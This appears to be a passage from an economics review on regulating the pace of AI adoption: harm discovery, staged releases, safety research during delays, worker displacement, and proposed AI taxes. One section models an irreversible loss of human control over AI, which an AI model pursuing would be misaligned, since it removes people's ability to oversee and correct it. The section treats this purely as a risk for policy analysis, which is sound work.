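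### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many possible misuses without wide adoption. This assumption is reasonable for abilities that specialists can test in advance, such as breaking into computer networks. It is less reasonable for the effect of chatbots on how pupils learn over several years, because a country that kept chatbots out of its schools could know very little about that effect even after a decade.

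Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods and assumes that a harm can be discovered only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people or firms that adopt it, so discovery is certain if all of them do.

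Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 100 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the damage would be 300. The expected damage is 105, so a regulator who could never learn more would reject the technology. The table shows the expected total over both periods if the regulator can learn from use and then makes the best choice for the second period.

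| Share adopting in the first period | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 27.5 | 10 |
| All | 60 | −10 |

If adoption can be undone, the regulator should let everyone adopt immediately. The expected loss in the first period is 5, but there is a 65% chance of finding that the technology is safe and gaining 100 in the second. If adoption can't be undone, full adoption exposes everyone to lasting damage, so the best first step is to let slightly less than half of users adopt.

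Learning can also make an optimistic regulator more careful. If the chance of harm were 30%, the expected damage would be 90, and a regulator who couldn't learn would allow full adoption. One who could learn from use, but couldn't reverse adoption, would start with about 58% adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's research, therefore goes too far when it concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if only real use reveals harm. His results support that conclusion when adoption can be undone, but not in general.

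Gans calls finding harms without real use "lab learning", and he thinks improving it could be the cheapest way to learn. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis predictor, which used existing records, is an example. He also notes that countries can learn from each other's experience. This gives each country a reason to let others take the risk first, so the world may learn too slowly.

The main weakness of Gans's argument for speed is its assumption that use reveals harm immediately. When harm builds up gradually, as with a tool that erodes doctors' skills, regulators need users and time to detect it. A few users may be enough, so regulators could learn nearly as much from a trial in 50 hospitals as from a national launch. Regulators apply the same reasoning when they issue permits for driverless taxis in stages.

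Both models also assume that the technology either is or isn't harmful, and that this doesn't change as it improves. That assumption can make quiet years look more reassuring than they are. Several safe years with chatbots that only answer questions are weak evidence about agents that can operate a company's computers. Each large jump in ability should raise μ again, at least for the uses it makes possible.

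### Liability or restrictions in advance

Gans also compared four ways for a government to deal with a technology that may prove harmful in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In the paper, scientists can improve either of two competing technologies, and firms choose which to use. The government can ban the use of a technology with proven harms, ban further research on it, tax its use, or hold firms liable for harm after it occurs. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

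Banning research performs worst because it leaves a harmful technology in use while preventing anyone from improving it. Suppose a technology produces 100 and causes damage of 150. Nobody should use it yet, but if research raised its output to 200 while the damage stayed the same, it would be worth using. If damage instead grew in proportion to output, no improvement would make the technology worth using. Gans's argument for continued research therefore depends on damage not growing with capability, the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's main assumption.

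Liability has an advantage over the tax here because Gans assumes the government can tax only proven harms. If the rival technology has a 30% chance of causing damage of 150, its users pay no tax, so they ignore an expected harm of 45. Under a liability rule, they know they may have to pay later. If they can pay at most the 100 they produce, they expect to pay 30, which is much closer to 45. A tax on expected harm would lead to the best choices, but a government might find it hard to tax a product that hasn't hurt anyone.

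The same example shows the limit of liability, since a firm that can lose at most 100 treats damage of 10,000 as though it were 100. Gans accepts that prohibition becomes more attractive when harm is very large, and that it is optimistic to assume liability can be enforced at all. A court might work out what a hospital owes an injured patient, but it would struggle to divide responsibility for a small shift in millions of people's political opinions.

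Liability can also fail when a developer has plenty of money but is too optimistic. Suppose a release would earn the developer $60 million but might cause $1 billion in harm. The regulator puts the chance at 10%, so it expects $100 million in harm. The developer puts it at 2% and expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the product. The regulator could correct this by charging five times the harm, but only if it knew what the developer believed. Under the same charge, a developer that shared the regulator's view would expect to pay $500 million and might abandon a product worth $200 million.

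### Limited releases and speed limits

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a solution that doesn't require the regulator to know developers' beliefs. The regulator either allows a product at once or first requires a test on a limited number of users. After the test, it approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In their model, this approach produces the best outcome for society, while taxes on expected or actual harm generally don't.

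A test with more users reveals more but also causes more harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something useful rises quickly at first and then more slowly as users are added. For example, if a test with 10,000 users were certain to reveal the risks, one with 2,500 might have a 50% chance and one with 100 a 10% chance. This makes small trials more useful than they are in Gans's model, where the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use.

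Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real case of a company limiting use to learn about risks. The example is imperfect because Anthropic's announcement emphasised a different reason for delay, which was to allow time for repairs. The vetted companies were also unlikely to misuse the model, so their experience would reveal little about what criminals might do with it. A limited test is useful for learning about risks only if its users resemble later users.

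A regulator could also raise the limit gradually instead of making one decision after a test. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by use in one model and recommends a cap on how much a technology can expand in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and more slowly after bad news. For example, it might let a tenth of hospitals use a diagnostic system this year, then a quarter next year if no serious problem appears.

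They prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what a firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The firm has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure, so the cap stops it from expanding too fast. If the firm still wants to expand more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so firms can trust that it will continue.

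Where a regulator should set the cap depends on the chance and size of the harm, so the proof alone can't determine it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that choice to democratic debate and think AI may still be some distance from needing a cap. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. That is fair for the models of 2023, but it leaves open whether a limit would be premature for models that can break into well-defended networks.

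### Using the delay to make AI safer

Delay can reveal a danger, but it can reduce the danger only if someone uses the time to research safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and researching safety. The danger in the paper's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the developer paused and used all its computing power to serve customers, no new dangers would appear, but it would gain no safety knowledge, and the risk from existing models would continue.

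Li Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the limit is 30 months. To stay below the risk cap, safety research has to halve the risk from the final model almost six times. This takes about 17 months if each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If research is only half as productive, it takes 34 months, and the regulator can't meet both limits.

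The proposed policy is to do safety research first and then resume development. The developer's computing power quadruples every year, so after waiting a year, the developer could follow its original path with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to meet both limits, Li Gan estimates the chance of catastrophe at 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

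These percentages are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The calculation is more useful as a guide to what a regulator should ask before agreeing to a delay. A developer that requests 12 months should be able to say what research it will do and how outsiders could tell after six months whether the research is working.

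## Slowing adoption to protect workers

Delay can also give workers time to find other jobs. Suppose AI replaces 300 clerks in a town whose college can retrain 100 people a year. If employers replace 100 clerks a year, each clerk can start a course at once. If they replace all 300 in the first year, 100 clerks have to wait a year for a place and another 100 have to wait two. The town loses the same number of jobs either way, but some of the clerks who wait may give up on working.

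### The same job losses in 4.4 years or 14.6

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this problem for a whole economy. AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, and a tenth of that change has already happened at the start. The share of the change completed after t years is

a = 1 ÷ (1 + 9e^(−κt))

where κ sets the speed. This gives the usual S-shaped curve of adoption. The share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is

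0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

The rate of job losses peaks at 0.35 × κ ÷ 4, when the change is half complete. A higher κ raises this peak proportionally but doesn't change total job losses, because the losses also end sooner.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (κ) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak job losses in a year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.8% |
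| Total job losses, as a share of the workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The last row depends on how quickly people can retrain. Levy Yeyati assumes that the economy can move at most 2.6% of the workforce into new jobs each year, which equals the peak of the slow path. If U is the share of the workforce that is retraining or waiting to, and Z is the maximum, the share that finds new work each year is

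Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U ÷ Z))

The figure of 1.26 comes from the records of a US federal training programme. It means workers need an average of about nine and a half months when there is no queue. The table shows how the wait grows if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up.

| Share of the workforce in the queue | Share that finds new work each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 12 months |
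| 5% | 2.4% | 25 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 46 months |

While they wait, workers sometimes get a chance to claim disability insurance or retire early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than carrying on. A longer queue makes them more likely to leave because they would have to wait longer for a new job. Wages in the new jobs also fall when many retrained workers arrive at once. In a workforce of 100 million, 8.2 million people would leave for good on the fast path, compared with 2.5 million on the slow one.

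The 8% is based on a 2024 US survey of people who had lost their jobs, whereas the 26% is a prediction. The survey found that older workers were more likely to leave, with a rate of about 18% for people aged 55 to 67 and 4% for those aged 20 to 34.

### How large the productivity gain has to be

The economy ends up equally productive on both paths, so the fast path's advantage is an earlier gain, equivalent to about six extra years of the full gain before discounting. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the gain must be to make up for the extra harm to workers.

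If only market output counts, the answer is 12.0%. About 8.1 points of this make up for the lost earnings of people who leave the labour force, and 3.8 for the time people spend in the queue. The welfare calculation also includes the value of time outside work, when people can rest or look after their families. Levy Yeyati puts that value at 58% of the lost earnings, so only 42% of the 8.1 points, or 3.4 points, count as a loss, and the total falls to 7.2%.

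Most of the estimates Levy Yeyati uses for comparison are lower than this. One based on the hours workers say AI saves them is 1.4%, and two from the OECD, for a ten-year period, are 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest justifies the fast path on the welfare measure, and none justifies it on market output.

These results depend heavily on what share of work AI eventually takes over, which nobody knows. The welfare figure is 7.2% if that share is 35%, but 3.8% if it is 25% and 9.9% if it is 45%. The model also assumes that people lose jobs in proportion to the work AI takes over. That may be too pessimistic, since in French research cited by Levy Yeyati, firms that adopted AI increased employment on average.

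### More retraining or slower adoption?

The most important unknown for policy is how many people the economy can retrain. The next table shows the gain needed to justify fast adoption at different retraining capacities.

| Share of the workforce that can move to new jobs each year | Gain needed, welfare | Gain needed, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
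| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The figures are lower in the last row because many people give up even when adoption is slow, so its speed makes less difference. This is a weak argument for fast adoption in a country with little retraining.

Doubling retraining capacity from 2.63% to 5.25% brings the welfare figure below both OECD estimates. If either estimate is right, a government that could double capacity cheaply would do better to do so than to slow adoption. Suppose 100 million workers each produce $150,000 a year and each extra retraining place costs $20,000 (both dollar figures are invented). Doubling capacity for ten years would cost about $525 billion, while slowing adoption would give up about $3.6 trillion of output before discounting, even at the lower OECD estimate. But if AI raises productivity by only 1.4%, slowing adoption is better even with twice the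 capacity.

Retraining capacity would be hard to add in time. A capacity of 2.63% would move about 4.5 million Americans a year into new jobs. In its 2024 programme year, the main federal programme trained 37,119 workers who had lost their jobs, although employers and colleges retrain people too. If capacity started at 2.63% and grew by 5% a year, the welfare figure would fall only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Governments would therefore have to build most of the capacity before the peak, and many of the places would be empty until then.

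More course places would help only if the courses lead to jobs. Levy Yeyati assumes they do and hasn't measured how completion rates change as courses fill up.

### Layoffs and missing hires in 2026

Employers' announcements suggest that AI is already replacing workers. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

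National figures show a much smaller effect. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 60,000 a year. By comparison, Levy Yeyati's slow path begins with job losses of about 0.9% of the workforce a year, or 1.6 million Americans. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get those jobs.

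Companies' explanations for job cuts can overstate or understate the role of AI. A firm that is cutting staff because sales are weak may attribute the cuts to AI, since that sounds better to investors, while one that is replacing workers with AI may not mention it for fear of bad publicity.

Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

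AI could have caused a gap of that size. The 2.2% of working hours that US workers said AI saved in early 2026 equals the full-time work of roughly 3.5 million people. Because the time saved is spread across many jobs, an employer might not be able to eliminate any one of them, but it can leave a vacancy open once fifty people each save a fiftieth of their time. This would reduce hiring before it caused layoffs.

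The timing suggests that AI isn't the whole explanation. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced many people with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be slightly less than the first year of losses on Levy Yeyati's slow path. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled.

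If AI harms workers mainly by reducing hiring, several proposed remedies target the wrong people. A tax on layoffs wouldn't apply to a firm that stops recruiting graduates, and it would make firms more reluctant to hire people they might later have to dismiss. Programmes for people who have lost their jobs don't help people looking for their first. Research that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite suggests that AI is affecting entry-level workers most.

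### Why firms might automate too much

A firm that automates a job usually ignores the effect on everyone else in the retraining queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs 2.51 years of average earnings, and slightly more than half of this falls on other people in the queue. If the firm waited five years, the total cost would be 1.22 years of earnings.

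At average earnings of $60,000, waiting would therefore save workers about $77,000. Suppose the firm gains $50,000 by automating the job now instead of in five years. If it doesn't have to pay for the workers' losses, it will automate now, and society will be $27,000 worse off. A tax that was highest at the peak and then fell would give the firm a reason to wait. A tax announced years in advance could instead make firms hurry to automate before it began.

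Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas identify a different cost that firms ignore. Workers are also customers, so they spend less when they lose income, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms compete in an industry where each worker earns $100 a day and AI can do the same job for $30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Automating a job then saves the firm $70 a day but reduces the industry's sales by $35, of which the firm itself loses only $5. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the daily cost of fitting AI into the firm rises from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. Each firm automates until that cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus its own $5 loss. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 in lost sales from the $70 saving and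 stop when the cost reached $35.

| | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit per original job | $1.60 | $6.10 |
| Income that workers lose per original job | $45.50 | $24.50 |

Owners and workers both do worse when each firm decides alone. But a firm that stopped at 35% while the other six went to 65% would lose $2.90 per job instead of gaining $1.60, so no firm can afford to hold back. An agreement between the firms would fail because each would profit by breaking it.

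Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is $30 in this example. Each firm would then stop automating at 35%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't have this effect. If the government took a quarter of every firm's profit, 65% would still be the most profitable level of automation. Retraining would help, because workers who earn more in their next jobs also spend more. If workers recovered 60% of their lost income instead of 30%, the gap between the two columns would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. If they recovered more than they had lost, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be better than a tax.

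The result depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. An insurance clerk doesn't spend half of their income on insurance, and if the share were 5%, the gap would be only 3 percentage points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others, so a model of a single industry understates the problem.

A more serious weakness is the treatment of prices. In the model, firms produce as much as before, so when spending falls, they sell the same quantity for less. The calculation counts the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to their customers, so it exaggerates the total loss.

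Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't say that firms are already caught in this trap, but they suggest watching for profits that fall while firms lay off many workers, especially in industries with many small competitors. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so falling profits would be hard to explain without lost demand, though an ordinary recession could also cause them.

Automation can happen too fast when displaced workers can't borrow, even if demand holds up. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms ignore the hardship of people who need time to change jobs and can't borrow to support themselves in the meantime. Suppose a worker loses a job that pays $60,000 a year, retrains for a year, and then takes one that pays $50,000. A loan would let the worker spread the lost income over many years, but without one they may have to take the first poor job available.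 This problem would arise even with a single firm, whereas the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe requires competition.

A government can ease that hardship directly by paying people while they look for work. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Some evidence suggests that longer benefits keep people in the labour force. Among Americans who had been unemployed for at least six months between 2007 and 2011, about 9.3% a month stopped looking for work. Ten extra weeks of benefits reduced that share by about half a percentage point. Anyone who stays also takes up a place in the queue, so longer benefits work best alongside more retraining.

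### When to start taxing AI

A government might do better to subsidise AI at first and tax it later. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach this conclusion in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* by studying how AI changes the pay gap between office and manual workers.

Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 and an electrician $60,000, and the government taxes the better-paid group to help the other. If it taxes the accountant too heavily, the accountant will work less or take an easier job. If AI lowers the accountant's pay to $65,000, there is less inequality to correct, and the easier job becomes less tempting. Growiec and colleagues find that the government should then subsidise AI. If AI lowers the accountant's pay further, to $45,000, the electrician earns more, and more AI would widen the gap. The government should then tax AI and subsidise manual work.

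The suggested sign to watch for is office workers starting to consider manual jobs. The fall in white-collar employment since 2023 may be an early hint, but relative pay matters more here than the number of jobs. The model doesn't include unemployment or the cost of changing jobs, and it doesn't give a tax rate, so it is a better guide to when a tax might begin than to how high it should be.

Such a tax may only be needed temporarily. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite earlier research by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and young people choose their careers knowing what robots can do.

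Nobody can be sure in advance whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. Choi and Connell (2026) argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that this uncertainty makes any fixed tax policy too fragile. One alternative is to make the tax rate depend on what happens to jobs.

### A 3% tax on AI companies

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would slow AI adoption to protect workers. Representative Greg Casar introduced it with two other Democrats on August 6, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

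Companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them would pay the larger of two amounts, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens (pieces of text) that their models process
- 3% of what they earn from AI services, including certain sales to related companies.

The 3% of AI revenue would normally be the larger amount. The 2% of token value would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, which might happen if it gave most of its service away. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and up to a fifth of it could go to training.

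These rates are too low to slow automation much. Suppose AI that costs $10,000 a year replaces a worker who earned $60,000. The employer would pay $300 a year under the new tax but would save $4,590 a year in payroll tax on the worker's wage. Casar objects that the tax system rewards automation with this saving, but his bill would cancel only about a fifteenth of it. In the seven-firm example, the right tax is 30% of the worker's wage, or $18,000 here. Even if workers spent only 5% of their income on the industry's products, the right tax would be $1,800.

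The tax would also shrink as AI became cheaper. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, then after one year the AI in this example would cost $770 and the tax would be about $23, even though replacing the worker would be more profitable than before.

A small tax may still be a sensible way to raise money. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. They would still owe a tax on revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has suggested taking 3% of the revenue from using AI models.

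Levy Yeyati's model shows a flaw in linking the tax rate to unemployment. The bill's measure of unemployment counts people who are looking for work or have stopped because they think there is none, but it leaves out those who retire early or claim disability insurance. If many displaced workers left the labour force this way, measured unemployment could fall, which would lower the tax rate. Tying the rate to the share of people with jobs in each age group would avoid this.

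Companies would also have ways to pay less of the tax. A firm that sells design software with built-in AI for a single price could say that little of that price is for the AI. The rule on related companies makes it harder to sell AI cheaply to a subsidiary that then resells it. Open-weight models are the larger gap, because users can run them without buying anything from the developer. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. But a growing firm could say that it cut no jobs and just didn't need to hire, and tax inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

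### The case against slowing automation

The main drawback is lost output. A tax high enough to move an economy from Levy Yeyati's fast path to the slow one would reduce output by about six years' worth of the full productivity gain. If that gain is 9.4%, the loss is more than half of one year's output before discounting. It would fall on everyone who would have had cheaper goods or better services, including most workers. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that wages can keep rising even if owners of capital receive a growing share of income. That is true on average, but it doesn't help workers who lose their jobs late in their careers and never work again.

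A tax on AI also affects uses that replace nobody. The economist Anton Korinek, an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, recommends distinguishing between AI services that people consume and AI that firms use to produce something else. Taxing a family's chatbot subscription makes it more expensive, while taxing the AI that a factory uses raises the price of whatever the factory makes and may lead it to use a less efficient method. But a tax on consumers alone wouldn't slow automation at work, so a government that wants to protect jobs by taxing AI has to accept some inefficiency.

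Foreign competition makes a high tax harder to sustain. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would weaken American competitiveness. Few firms would move abroad to avoid a tax of $300 a job, but at $18,000 a company could close its American call centre and buy the service from a country without the tax, so the workers would lose their jobs anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this risk and suggest a similar tax on imports, as some governments impose for carbon emissions. That would be difficult for services, because customs officers can't tell whether a person or an AI answered the phone.

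Officials would also have to decide what counts as automation. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, asks, "What counts as one robot?" If ten designers use AI to do the work of twenty, their employer has arguably automated ten jobs or none. To apply the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, officials would need to count the automated jobs at every firm. They think tax authorities could estimate this well enough from payroll and AI purchase records. Those records would show that a firm bought AI and employs ten designers, but not how many it would have hired without AI.

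Casar's bill avoids that question by taxing AI sales, so it would also tax AI that helps people do their jobs. A government could instead protect particular jobs, as bills requiring human operators in lorries would, or restrict dismissals, as Chinese rulings have. Both approaches partly protect people who already have jobs, but neither gives employers a reason to hire the graduates missing from the 2026 figures.

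Other measures would be useful whether or not AI replaces many workers. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* recommends, among other things, reforming unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. Two members of the House have proposed a tax credit for 30% of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would help people who still have an employer. Training places for people already in the queue would need public funding, and at the speeds in Levy Yeyati's fast path, that funding would have to start before unemployment rose.
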